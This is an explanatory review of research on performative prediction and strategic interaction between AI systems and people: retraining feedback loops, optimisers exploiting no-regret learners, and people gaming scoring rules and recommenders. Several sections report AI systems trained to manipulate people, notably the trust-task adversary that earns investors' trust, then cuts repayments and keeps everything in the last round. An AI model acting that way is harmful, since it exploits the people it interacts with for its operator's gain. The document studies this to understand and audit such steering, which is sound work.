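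Memory can make a response stronger than it first appears. In one of Brown and colleagues' examples, the new average is 1 + ε × (previous average) + ε × θ, where θ is the prediction. Retraining converges only if ε is below 0.5, whereas without memory it would converge for ε below 1. With ε = 0.6, raising the prediction by one unit adds 0.6 to the average at first. If the prediction stays there, 60% of each increase carries over to the next average, and the total effect reaches 0.6/(1 − 0.6) = 1.5, which is too strong for retraining to settle.

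A second kind of memory slows people's response without making it any stronger in the end. Suppose that each week, viewers of the video close 20% of the gap between what they do now and their full response, 1 + εθ. They start at 1 minute, and the platform deploys a prediction of 1.

**A single deployment can make ε look too small.** With ε = 0.5, the full response is 1.5 minutes, but after a week the average is only 1.1. An analyst who compares the two weeks would estimate ε at 0.1. With ε = 1.5, the average after a week is 1.3, and the same comparison would give an estimate of 0.3, which is well inside the safe range. But weekly retraining would actually make the predictions grow without limit, with each step 10% larger than the last.

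Hardt shows that two retrainings are enough to measure ε if people respond immediately and by a constant rule, because ε then equals the ratio of the second change in the model to the first. If viewers respond slowly and the true ε is 0.5, weekly retraining produces predictions of 1, 1.1 and 1.19, so the ratio is 0.9. An analyst who took this ratio as ε would overestimate the feedback, although in this simple case the same data still give the right end point, 2. Hardt notes that if the response rule changes between rounds, the ratio no longer measures the feedback alone.

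**When to retrain.** With ε = 0.5, weekly retraining brings average viewing within 0.1 of its final value in 22 weeks, using 22 models. Retraining every ten weeks takes 40 weeks to get that close but uses only 4 models. Waiting also gives a better estimate of ε, which is about 0.45 after ten weeks of the first deployment.

Brown and colleagues found the same trade-off in a simulation of loan applicants. Three groups heard about each new model at different times, and the lender either retrained every round or waited until all three had caught up. Retraining every round always converged in less time, while waiting needed fewer retrainings except when people responded very strongly. The groups eventually had equal results, but over the first ten rounds the best-informed group received about 2% more favourable predictions than the worst-informed one under either schedule.

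Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an institution has no clear way to check whether people follow a fixed rule of this kind. Outside events also change behaviour, as when spam dropped after McColo went offline. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, study data that shift both because people respond to the model and because of outside events. The stable point then moves over time, and retraining can at most follow it.

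### Systems that act over many steps

Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty because a policy affects both which situations arise and how people behave in them. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) shows that mixing policies solves the problem less completely than mixing predictive models does.

Mandal distinguishes two kinds of stability. A mixture is *locally stable* if no small change of policy looks like an improvement in the situations that the deployed policies reach. It is *globally stable* if no other policy, however different, would do better in the environments that the deployed policies produce. A tutoring system that never sets hard exercises could be locally stable, because it rarely has pupils who have practised them and so gains nothing from teaching such pupils better.

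A learning procedure can reach local stability however people respond, with a remaining gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds. Global stability is sometimes impossible to reach. Mandal constructs an environment in which every mixture of policies falls short of it by at least a fixed amount. The shortfall can be kept small if there is a limit on how much the policy can alter what happens next, but a learner with access only to the results of its own policies cannot always eliminate it by training longer.

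Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games*, extend the stability results to several agents that learn side by side, proving that a stable equilibrium exists if the environment is not too sensitive to the agents' policies. All these results are about stable policies, whereas *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* aims for optimal ones. Mandal notes that methods of this kind need extra assumptions.

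### An experiment on self-fulfilling predictions

Accuracy can also rise without retraining if people adapt to the predictions. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested this with a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Participants could take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. The prediction was fixed before participants chose, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more.

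In a one-round study with 601 people, about 43% still gave up the dollar and took only Box B when they believed an AI had made the prediction, compared with 15% when a random generator had filled the box.

In another study, 201 participants played five rounds and saw a supposed AI prediction after each one. Without their knowledge, the predictions were fixed. 100 participants were always told they had been predicted to take only Box B, and the other 101 that they had been predicted to take both boxes. Overall accuracy still rose from 50.7% in the first round to 59.2% in the last. The whole rise came from the group told they would take both. The share of that group taking only Box B fell to 30.6%, so the prediction was right about 69% of the time. Accuracy in the other group stayed near 50%.

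Naito and Shirado see this as consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy, but simple learning from rewards could also explain the rise. Participants in the first of these groups found Box B empty every time, so those who took only that box earned nothing until they switched. The study had no repeated version with a random generator, which would have helped separate the two explanations. Participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy hardly changed, averaging about 58%.

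The payments show that predictive accuracy is a poor measure of whether a system serves people well. Participants whose choices the AI predicted more accurately earned at most $1 a round, because Box B was always empty for them, while the others earned at least $3.

### Why a stable result can be bad for people

Retraining can settle on a bad outcome. Suppose that 10% of a group of borrowers default at the normal interest rate and 20% at a high one, and that the bank charges the high rate if it predicts more than 15%. A prediction of 10% leads to the normal rate and 10% defaults, while a prediction of 20% leads to the high rate and 20% defaults. Both predictions are exactly right, so retraining will never move the bank from one to the other, and the outcome depends on where it started. Under the second prediction, twice as many people default and everyone pays more. Trivedi and colleagues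 warn that deploying an AI system can tip a society from one such equilibrium into a worse one, and that getting back may be difficult or impossible.

A related problem is that retraining can lead the video platform to rank a less appealing video above a more appealing one. Suppose one video would attract 1 minute of viewing without promotion and has an ε of 0.5, while another would attract 1.2 minutes but has an ε of 0.2, so promotion affects it less. Retraining settles on predictions of 2 minutes for the first and 1.5 for the second. Both predictions are correct, but the first video ranks higher because promotion works better on it. Hardt's result about rankings does not rule this out, since it assumes that promotion affects all videos equally.

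Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that one can always predict social events accurately and efficiently, no matter how the predictions influence them. But he also shows that such predictions are often undesirable. High accuracy may therefore mean only that the system's forecasts match how people behave in response to them.

Low accuracy can be just as misleading. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that the purpose of predicting an illness is often to prevent it. The hospital would do best for its patients by always predicting 30%, because nurses would then phone every month and only 10% of patients would come back. That prediction would be 20 points too high, but retraining the model to correct the error would stop the phone calls.

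## Can an AI exploit the way people learn?

An AI system that plans ahead can choose what people experience now to change what they do later, whereas a platform that retrains every week only reacts to what people have just done. Researchers study this kind of planning as a repeated game between an *optimiser*, which plans, and a *learner*, which finds out by trial and error which actions give it a higher payoff. The usual benchmark is the payoff the optimiser would get as the leader in a Stackelberg game. An optimiser that gets more than this is exploiting the learning process.

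### A seller who starts by giving things away

*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) considers a seller who offers the same buyer one item in every round. In the paper's example, the item is worth 0.25 to the buyer in half of the rounds, 0.5 in a quarter of them and 1 in the remaining quarter. The buyer knows the current value but has to bid before learning the price, like an advertiser who bids for a search term without knowing the search engine's minimum price. A seller who always charges the same price earns at most 0.25 a round on average, or 300 over 1,200 rounds.

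The seller can do better by giving the item away for 600 rounds and then charging 1. For each of the three values, the buyer keeps a running total of its earnings from bidding and continues to bid while that total is above zero.

- When the item is worth 1, the buyer gains 1 from each free item and loses nothing on the paid ones, so the bidding never stops.
- When it is worth 0.5, the buyer gains 0.5 from each free item and loses 0.5 on each paid one. The gains last until the very end.
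- When it is worth 0.25, the buyer gains 0.25 from each free item and loses 0.75 on each paid one. The gains run out at round 800.

The seller therefore sells in all 200 rounds from 601 to 800, and in about half of the 400 after that. Revenue is 400, a third more than with a fixed price. With a larger menu of bids, the seller can collect almost everything the item is worth to the buyer, which is 600 in this example. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends this result to auctions with several buyers.

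Braverman and colleagues point out that a buyer who pays 1 for something worth 0.25, foolish as that looks, has no way of knowing whether the high prices will last. Refusing to bid above the item's value helps only partly. Suppose the seller accepts bids of 0.5 throughout, and bids of 0.25 only after the first 400 rounds. When the item is worth 1, the buyer keeps paying 0.5 to the end, because bids of 0.25 never make up for their late start. The seller earns 350.

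### Which learners are vulnerable

The buyer's mistake is hard to see by the usual standard for learning algorithms. A learner's *regret* is the total that the best single action would have earned, minus what the learner actually earned:

regret = max_a Σ_t u(a, t) − Σ_t u(a_t, t)

Here u(a, t) is the payoff from action *a* in round *t*, and a_t is the action the learner chose. A no-regret learner's regret per round shrinks towards zero. Many standard no-regret algorithms are also *mean-based*, meaning they rarely choose an action whose total payoff so far is clearly below the best action's. The buyer in the example learns this way.

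*Swap regret* is a stricter measure. For each action the learner chose, it measures how much more the learner would have gained by switching to the action that would have done best in those rounds, then adds up these missed gains over all the actions. Low swap regret guarantees low regret, but not the other way round.

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that an optimiser can earn almost as much per round against any no-regret learner as a leader would. The optimiser plays the leader's strategy in every round, adjusted slightly so that the response it wants is strictly the learner's best one. Because the optimiser's strategy never changes, the learner settles on that response. The proof assumes that the learner has no pointless actions, meaning ones that some mixture of the others always matches or beats.

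The optimiser cannot earn noticeably more than a leader if any one of these conditions holds:

- The two sides' payoffs always add up to the same amount, so that whatever one gains the other loses.
- The learner has only two actions. Replacing one of them with the other then amounts to playing a single action throughout, so a learner without regret has no swap regret either.
- The learner has no swap regret.

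In some games, however, an optimiser playing against a mean-based learner with three actions can earn more than a leader could. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that low swap regret is both necessary and sufficient to prevent this. For any learner without it, there is a game in which an optimiser earns more than the leader's payoff.

### A game worked through

Deng and colleagues prove their point with a small game. In the version below, 0.1 stands in for a small number in their proof. The first figure in each cell is the optimiser's payoff and the second is the learner's.

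| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser would get 2 if it played Bottom while the learner played Right. A leader cannot achieve this. If it plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the leader gets −2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, no response gives the leader more than 0 on average. The leader's payoff is therefore 0.

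Now suppose the learner sees, after each round, the payoff every action would have given. It starts with Left, always picks the action with the highest total payoff so far, and stays with its current action if there is a tie. The optimiser plays Top for 50 rounds and then Bottom for 50.

| Rounds | Optimiser plays | Learner plays | Totals afterwards (Left, Mid, Right) | Optimiser earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
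| 1–50 | Top | Left | 5, −50, 0 | 0 |
| 51–56 | Bottom | Left | −1, −44, 0 | 0 |
| 57–100 | Bottom | Right | −45, 0, 0 | 88 |

The first 50 rounds give Left a small lead and put Mid 50 points behind. Once the optimiser switches to Bottom, Left loses its lead within six rounds. Mid is now the best action, but it takes 50 rounds to make up its deficit, and in the meantime Right has the highest total. The optimiser averages 0.88 a round, whereas a leader would get 0.

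The learner finishes with −1, and the best single action would have earned 0, so the learner's regret is 1 over 100 rounds, which is close to perfect. Its swap regret is 45, because playing Mid in the 44 rounds when it chose Right would have earned 44 more, and playing Right in the 56 rounds when it chose Left would have earned 1 more.

*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains why the plan fails against a learner that avoids swap regret. Such a learner keeps a separate record of the rounds it spends on each action. After a round or two on Right, its record for those rounds shows that Mid would have done better, so it switches to Mid and the optimiser loses 2 a round. Braverman and colleagues give their buyer a similar defence. When the item is worth 0.5, the buyer also checks how it would have done by bidding as it does when the item is worth 0.25, and notices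 that it should have stopped at round 800. Against this buyer, the seller can do no better than charge the best fixed price.

The optimiser also has to stop playing Bottom after round 100. Otherwise Mid would pull ahead, and the optimiser would lose 2 in each further round. Deng and colleagues describe the search for the best plan as a control problem, in which the state is the learner's running total for each action and the optimiser steers those totals with its own moves. This assumes that people's behaviour changes but their response rule does not. An optimiser that assumed behaviour was fixed would have no reason to play Top for 50 rounds.

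### An adversary trained on a model of people

Some evidence suggests that it is useful to compare people to bidding programs, though the two differ. Braverman and colleagues cite a study of advertisers on the search engine Bing, most of whom bid much as no-regret learners would. Hartline reviews work by Nisan and Noti, whose method assumes that low regret is likely. Its predictions for experiments with people were more accurate than those of classical models. But someone who always chose perfectly would also have low regret, so these findings don't show that people learn in the vulnerable, mean-based way.

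In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) tested whether a machine could find and use weaknesses in how people learn. They first fitted a small neural network, the *learner model*, to data from people doing an ordinary version of a task. They then froze this model and used reinforcement learning to train a second network, the adversary, to steer it. Finally, they tried the adversary on new people recruited online.

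In the choice task, people repeatedly picked one of two squares and saw whether their choice had earned a reward. The adversary aimed to make people prefer one square, the target, but had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. The learner model was fitted to the choices of 484 people. When 157 other people faced the adversary, they picked the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards. In simulations, the learner model picked the target 76.4% of the time.

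In the simulations, the adversary rewarded the target heavily at first, then only occasionally, which saved rewards for later without changing the learner's choices much. It placed the other square's rewards in trials where the learner was unlikely to choose that square. For example, some simulated learners tended to return to the target after one unrewarded try of the other square, so the adversary placed the other square's rewards in the trials right after such a try.

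In the attention task, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols, and it received no information about the individual. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, while people who saw the symbols in random order made 9.5. The adversary had moved more of the rare symbols towards the end, when people made more mistakes, but not so many that people would stay alert for them.

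In each of the trust task's ten rounds, a human investor received 20 units and could pass any part of them to a trustee, played by the adversary. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the trustee decided how much to send back. One adversary, trained to earn as much as possible, began with generous repayments, cut them sharply once people had come to trust it, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary to make the two sides' earnings equal, and it left a smaller gap than the random trustee did. So the same method can be used to exploit people or to benefit them, depending on the objective.

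Steering people does not always leave them worse off. In the choice task, someone who always picked the target would have collected 25 rewards, the same as someone who always picked the other square. The trust task is closer to exploitation, because the first adversary profited at the investors' expense.

In the choice and trust tasks, the adversary responded to each person's history, but its strategy was already fixed. The learner model was trained only on data from people who faced no adversary, and Dezfouli and colleagues warn that such a model may predict badly in the unusual situations an adversary creates. They also report no test with people who knew about the adversary and tried to resist it. Their results come from people who encountered it for the first time, in a single session.

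### Later work on the same tasks

The choice task comes from a contest announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. Researchers competed to bias people's choices towards a target side while assigning 25 rewards to each side. The organisers recruited 3,521 people and paired each with one algorithm. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* describes an entry called RaCaS, which tried to use people's ability to spot patterns, even though that ability might seem to protect them. RaCaS rewarded the target side in a regular sequence with growing gaps, and interrupted the sequence when people chose the other side.

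*Attractor Inversion* models the choice and attention tasks with networks of only four units, small enough for researchers to see what each part does. In the choice task, the adversary mainly changed how the networks responded when they got no reward. The paper proposes a way to audit reward schedules for hidden steering, which would be useful for any product that gives out points or bonuses.

*Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (2025) has since used the same choice and trust tasks to test how vulnerable language models are to an adversary that tries to steer them. Such tests are weak evidence about people, because an adversary that learned to steer a language model might have little effect on a person. According to *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), language models' average choices look human in tasks where they learn from experience, but for a different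 reason. The models rely heavily on the most recent outcomes, and their choices after particular events differ greatly from people's.

### When people exploit the machine

People also take advantage of AI systems, and they can do so without a period of learning. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compares 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States, whose choices Karpus and others first reported in 2021. In one game, the first player can either end play at once, giving both players 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player can then give both players 70, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing.

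| Second players who chose 70 points each | With a human | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 34% |
| Japan | 66% | 56% |

The difference in Japan was small enough to be due to chance. Low expectations do not explain the American result, because when the second players chose, they already knew that the AI had trusted them. Feelings may explain part of it. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 0.7 on average, and Japanese participants rated theirs at 2.5.

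In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players choose at the same time, 49% of Americans cooperated with a human and 36% with an AI. In Japan the figures were 41% and 42%. Everyone played only once, so the study measures how willing people are to exploit a machine but cannot show whether they get better at it.

People may treat an AI worse than a person because nobody gets hurt when a machine loses. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* by having ChatGPT make decisions for a real participant, who received the resulting payoff. People still trusted less often when ChatGPT decided for their partner (62%, compared with 74% when the partner decided), and cooperated less often in the Prisoner's Dilemma (49%, compared with 56%). When they did not know whether their partner or ChatGPT was deciding, they behaved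 about as well as when they knew it was their partner. Disclosure therefore puts an operator at a disadvantage, since people behave worse towards a system they know to be an AI.

A machine that never changes its behaviour is easier to exploit. In *Evaluating Models of Human Behavior*, people played attackers against three computer-run defences. They found the fixed defence easiest to learn against, followed by one that chose at random according to a game-theoretic solution, and found one that adapted to them hardest.

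### Robots that lose their influence

Autonomous cars face the same difficulty, even when they plan for how people will respond. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025), people shared a simulated road with an autonomous car whose objective rewarded slowing the human driver down and penalised collisions. The car treated each encounter as a new Stackelberg game in which it moved first, and it assumed that the driver would respond to maximise their own score.

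Each participant met the car 36 times, in highway, intersection and roundabout settings. The 45 online participants chose from a menu whether to yield or pass, while another 10 people drove with a steering wheel and pedals. At first the car often got people to yield. By the last encounters, online participants passed it significantly more often, and the 10 drivers covered significantly more distance. The online roundabout was an exception, since people there had rarely yielded even at first.

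Better driving skills could have produced the same trend, so Sagheb and colleagues had the drivers practise without the autonomous car until they consistently reached expert scores. That leaves the explanation that the drivers learned what the car would do. The car's model predicted a reaction to each manoeuvre, but it predicted the same reaction on the thirtieth encounter as on the first.

Influence does not have to fade, though. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper from the same group, found that robots kept their influence for longer if they deliberately made their actions harder to anticipate. The 2025 paper instead gives the robot a model of how its present actions will change people's later responses. In studies with 11 people and a drone, and with 20 people and a simulated car, this approach maintained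 influence better than earlier methods over more than 25 encounters. The samples are small, but the results fit the theory that modelling how people learn lets a robot keep an advantage it would lose with a static model.

### What makes people easier or harder to exploit

**Memory.** The seller and the optimiser in the worked game both benefit from a learner that gives old rewards as much weight as new ones. If the learner remembered only the last ten rounds, the optimiser would earn 10 soon after the change to Bottom and then lose 88. But a short memory doesn't always protect the learner, because an optimiser that knows about it can plan for it. The adversary in Dezfouli and colleagues' study similarly exploited learners who went back to the target after a single disappointment.

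The optimiser therefore needs a good model of the particular learner. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, and it got the algorithm to choose the target about 73% of the time. The same adversary succeeded only 58% of the time against the model of human learners, and the adversary trained on human data succeeded only 55% of the time against Q-learning. People who learn in an unusual way, or who change how they learn, are harder to steer with a strategy fitted to the average person.

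**Small losses.** Hartline gives an example in which a learner loses 0.01 a round by making a mistake that earns the optimiser 1. Even a learner that will eventually have no swap regret may take a long time to correct this mistake. People have little reason to look closely at such small losses. In the choice task, each reward was worth one cent, and people might have been more careful if more had been at stake.

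The adversary could hide rewards from participants in the choice task because they never found out what they had missed. The drivers saw what the car did every time and could easily test what happened if they didn't yield. In theory, a mean-based learner is vulnerable even if it learns what reward every action would have brought. But people can do more with that information than keep a running total. For instance, they can use it to work out what the other side is trying to achieve.

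Being free to leave does not always protect a learner from exploitation. Braverman and colleagues' buyer could have stopped bidding in any round, but stayed because the early rounds had gone well. Investors in the trust task could also have kept all their money. Dezfouli and colleagues note that investors may grow cautious as the end approaches, because a selfish trustee has no reason to repay anything in the last round. The profit-seeking adversary still came out ahead, having earned investors' trust while many rounds remained.

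## How do people respond when an AI rewards them or learns from them?

Some lenders in Kenya score loan applicants on how they use their phones, and some applicants change their phone habits to get a better score. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a scam artist who used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's decisions for months, then took $30,000 in one day and vanished. Most people who adapt to an algorithm want something more modest, such as a slightly larger loan or better music recommendations. Experiments have measured how much people change their behaviour for rewards like these, and what they do when they know a system is learning from them.

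### A payment rule that people could game

Björkegren and colleagues tested whether a scoring rule works better if it accounts for people gaming it. They recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded over 1,000 features of their phone use, such as how many calls they made and when. Regulations ruled out real loans, so the app paid people for using their phones like a certain type of person. Participants earned 100 Kenyan shillings (about $1) a week for uploading their data, plus whatever they made from a weekly challenge, usually up to 1,000 shillings.

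In some weeks the app rewarded no particular behaviour, which showed how people normally used their phones. In others it offered a randomly chosen reward for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call. According to *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, the researchers also held focus groups to find the best tricks. They discussed these tricks with participants at enrolment to mimic what borrowers would learn in the long run.

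Some behaviours were much easier to change than others. An extra cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week, though with a wide margin of error. An extra cent for each person called during working hours led them to call only 0.5 more people. Rewarding missed incoming calls also led people to send more texts, perhaps to ask their friends to ring them.

Björkegren and colleagues used these responses to estimate a *manipulation cost*, c, for each behaviour. A reward of β per unit shifts a behaviour by β/c, as in Hennessy and Goodhart's example, but here c comes from data. This cost can also vary between people. Those at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th.

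The researchers then built two kinds of rule for predicting characteristics such as income. The *naive* rule fits people's normal behaviour, using a standard regression method that drops weak predictors. The *adjusted* rule chooses its weights to minimise the error after people have responded to those same weights. Each used at most three behaviours. For income, the weights were as follows, in US cents:

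| Behaviour | Manipulation cost, c | Naive weight | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Text received | 0.037 | +0.065 | 0 |
| Text sent or received, 6pm–10pm | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |
| Call made | 0.480 | +0.625 | +0.542 |

At the average cost, the model predicts that someone who knows the naive rule will send about 11 fewer texts a week (0.395/0.035) to look richer. Under the adjusted rule, the weight on sent texts would lead them to send only 3 fewer. Calls are much harder to manipulate, so their weight hardly changes.

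Subtracting a constant from each payment would not fully correct for gaming here, because some people shift their behaviour more than others for reasons unrelated to income. A smaller weight reduces the damage. Much of the adjusted rule's benefit came from allowing for these differences.

### What happened when people knew the rule

In the final stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings if it "guessed" that the participant was, for example, a high-income earner. Some people saw only what the app was trying to guess. Others also saw the formula and could move sliders to see what they would earn. A sample message in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) offered 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 more for every 10 texts sent or received in the evening, plus 5 for every 10 calls made. The rates were given per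 10 texts or calls because the researchers had found that people struggled with decimals.

The table below averages over all the targets, including income, intelligence and marital status. The error is the typical gap, in dollars, between what the app paid someone and what it should have paid given their true characteristic.

| | Naive rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast if nobody games the rule | 3.66 | 3.74 |
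| Forecast if people know the rule | 7.78 | 4.02 |
| Actual error, rule hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Actual error, rule disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Disclosing the naive rule raised its error by 23%. Disclosing the adjusted rule instead would result in an error only 9.3% higher than that of a hidden naive rule. Once people knew the formula, the adjusted rule's error was 11% lower than the naive rule's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was 19 cents and could easily be due to chance.

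People who knew only the target often guessed wrong about which behaviour the hidden rule rewarded. Björkegren and colleagues found that 61% of the measured changes in this group's behaviour went against the rule's incentives, although most of these changes were not statistically significant. When people saw the formula, 75% of the changes went the way it rewarded. The borrowers in Ghalme and colleagues' simulations also guessed badly, which raised the lender's error considerably. In the Nairobi experiment, by contrast, hiding the naive rule kept its error close to the level without gaming. One difference is that the simulated borrowers could narrowly miss a cut-off, whereas the app's payments rose smoothly.

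The experiment is good evidence that accounting for gaming can help, but it was a fairly easy test. Phone use explained only about 3% of the differences in income, so even an ungamed rule predicted income poorly. Each challenge also lasted only a week, so people had little time to discover new tricks or share them.

Björkegren and colleagues also simulated an operator who keeps retraining the naive rule on people's latest behaviour. After about four rounds, the retrained rule performed nearly as well as the adjusted rule, but then it began to get worse. The rule for intelligence eventually performed worse than it had before any retraining.

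### Drivers who log off together

A participant in Nairobi who sent fewer texts changed only their own payment, but ride-hailing drivers can change the fares, which rise when there are too few drivers for the passengers who want rides. In 2019, the Washington television station WJLA reported that Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport were switching off their apps together for a minute or two, then logging back in once the fares had gone up.

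A single driver who logs off barely affects supply and may miss a passenger. If many log off at once, the algorithm reacts to the shortage they have created. Each driver also has a reason to stay online while the others log off, so the tactic depends on drivers trusting each other or being able to see what the others are doing. Drivers waiting at the same airport can coordinate more easily than borrowers who have never met.

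In Zrnic and colleagues' terms, the drivers lead and the algorithm follows. The algorithm's speed helps the drivers, because a price that changed once a day would not reward a two-minute shortage.

### Redistribution rules designed by AI

Rewards can also lead people to cooperate. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) used reinforcement learning to design a rule for sharing money. Players in small groups received unequal sums and chose how much to put into a common fund. The fund grew, and the rule divided it among the players.

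The researchers trained neural networks to imitate human players, then searched for the rule that would win the most votes from these simulated people. This rule paid people largely according to the share of their own money they contributed. A poorer player who gave almost everything could therefore do well, while a rich player who gave little got little back. When real people tried this rule and alternatives designed by humans, most preferred the AI's rule.

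Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to a shared resource in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*. In each round, a planner handed out resources from a pool, and players decided how much to return with interest. If they kept too much, the pool ran down. The learned planner was more generous when the pool was fuller and temporarily gave less to players who had not reciprocated. It produced a larger and more equal surplus than the baseline rules. The researchers then wrote a similar rule that was easier to explain, and players preferred it.

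The aim of the optimisation matters. The 2022 system searched for a rule that players would vote for, and the 2025 system for one that maximised their total return. The adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained also relied on a model of human behaviour, but its objective was to make money at investors' expense.

### How well simulated people predicted real ones

In both redistribution studies, a rule developed on simulated players also worked with real ones. The simulations were therefore good enough to find a better rule, but they might still fail the harder test of accurately forecasting what people would do.

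The Nairobi experiment allows a comparison of forecasts and results. For the disclosed adjusted rule, the model forecast an error of $4.02, and the actual figure was $4.13. For the disclosed naive rule, it forecast $7.78, far above the actual $4.64. Real people did about a fifth of the damage that simulated people did:

- forecast increase in the naive rule's error from gaming: 7.78 − 3.66 = 4.12
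- actual increase from disclosing the rule: 4.64 − 3.78 = 0.86

The model correctly forecast which rule would do better, but badly overstated the difference. Its accuracy for the adjusted rule may be partly due to the rule's design. Putting small weights on easily changed behaviours gives people less reason to change them, so errors in estimating how hard that is matter less. An operator who relied on the model to estimate the harm from the existing naive rule would have been misled.

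Asking people to predict how others would respond was cheaper but cruder than running an experiment. Björkegren and colleagues surveyed 171 people, including researchers and online workers, about how Kenyans would respond to the incentives. The costs implied by their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with those from the experiment. The survey put the cost of sending a text at 3.8 and the cost of making a call that goes unanswered at 5.4, whereas in the experiment the second cost was about 55 times the first. Even so, adjusting the rules with the survey's costs substantially improved simulated performance for one of two targets and hardly changed it for the other.

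### Listeners who train a recommender

In the studies so far, people changed their behaviour to get paid. With a recommendation algorithm, the reward is what the system shows them next. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) compares a naive user, who picks whatever is most enjoyable now, with a strategic user, who also considers how each action will affect later recommendations.

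Suppose someone would get 1 unit of enjoyment from a cat video, but expects that watching it will fill their feed with cat videos worth 0.5 each. If they skip it, they expect a mix of videos worth 0.8 each. With three more videos to come, watching gives 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 and skipping gives 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, so they should watch. With five more, watching gives 3.5 and skipping gives 4, so they should skip. The better choice depends on how far ahead they look, even though their taste stays the same.

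To test whether people behave this way, Cen and colleagues built a music player, recruited 750 participants and analysed data from 657 of them. Everyone listened to two five-minute sessions of songs chosen at random, regardless of what they did, so differences between the groups could not come from better or worse recommendations.

Half of the participants expected personal recommendations at the end. The other half expected the researchers to use their behaviour to learn what people in general like. Before the second session, the researchers also gave each participant one of three descriptions of the algorithm:

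- It would pay more attention to likes and dislikes.
- It would pay more attention to how long they listened to each song.
- No description, only a request to behave as they would on a service like Spotify.

People who thought that likes and dislikes counted rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those who thought that listening time counted. The ratio given in the paper's abstract is 1.9, although these averages give about 1.8. The group that received no description rated about 3 fewer songs than the first group and 3 more than the second.

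Expecting personal recommendations also led participants to rate 3.6 more songs, skip 3 more within the first five seconds, and listen to each song for roughly a fifth less time. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to tell the algorithm more about their tastes. The effect on ratings was larger among people who often used music services (4.7 more ratings) than among those who rarely did (1.5 more). Age made no consistent difference.

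One result fits the theory less well. If people rate songs to improve their own recommendations, the description of the algorithm should matter most to those who expect recommendations. Cen and colleagues found no significant evidence of this. The paper suggests that people may have carried over habits from real services. They may also have wanted to help the researchers learn, even with nothing to gain themselves.

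Cen and colleagues argue that their results cannot all be explained by participants doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. People who were told that listening time counted gave fewer likes and dislikes than people given no description, though neither group's instructions mentioned ratings. People who expected recommendations clicked more on the player's other controls, which no instructions mentioned either.

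The survey afterwards suggests that such behaviour is common outside the laboratory. Nearly half of the participants reported trying to influence the algorithms they use. Some ignored things they liked so that they would not see too many of them, and others browsed privately or kept separate accounts for different moods.

### Giving up money to teach fairness

People will also train a system they will never use. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, but people often reject offers that seem unfair.

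Participants responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6, half from an AI and half from another person. One group was told nothing about training. The other group saw a webcam icon and a caption on every round as a reminder that an AI would learn from their choices. This group expected to meet that AI in a later session with higher bonuses.

In the first experiment, with 217 people, those who thought they were training the AI rejected more offers of $3 or less. They may have done this because a fairer AI would make them better offers later. The second experiment, with 339 people, therefore added a group whose AI would make offers only to other people. This group also rejected more unfair offers than the control group, and about as many as those training an AI for themselves.

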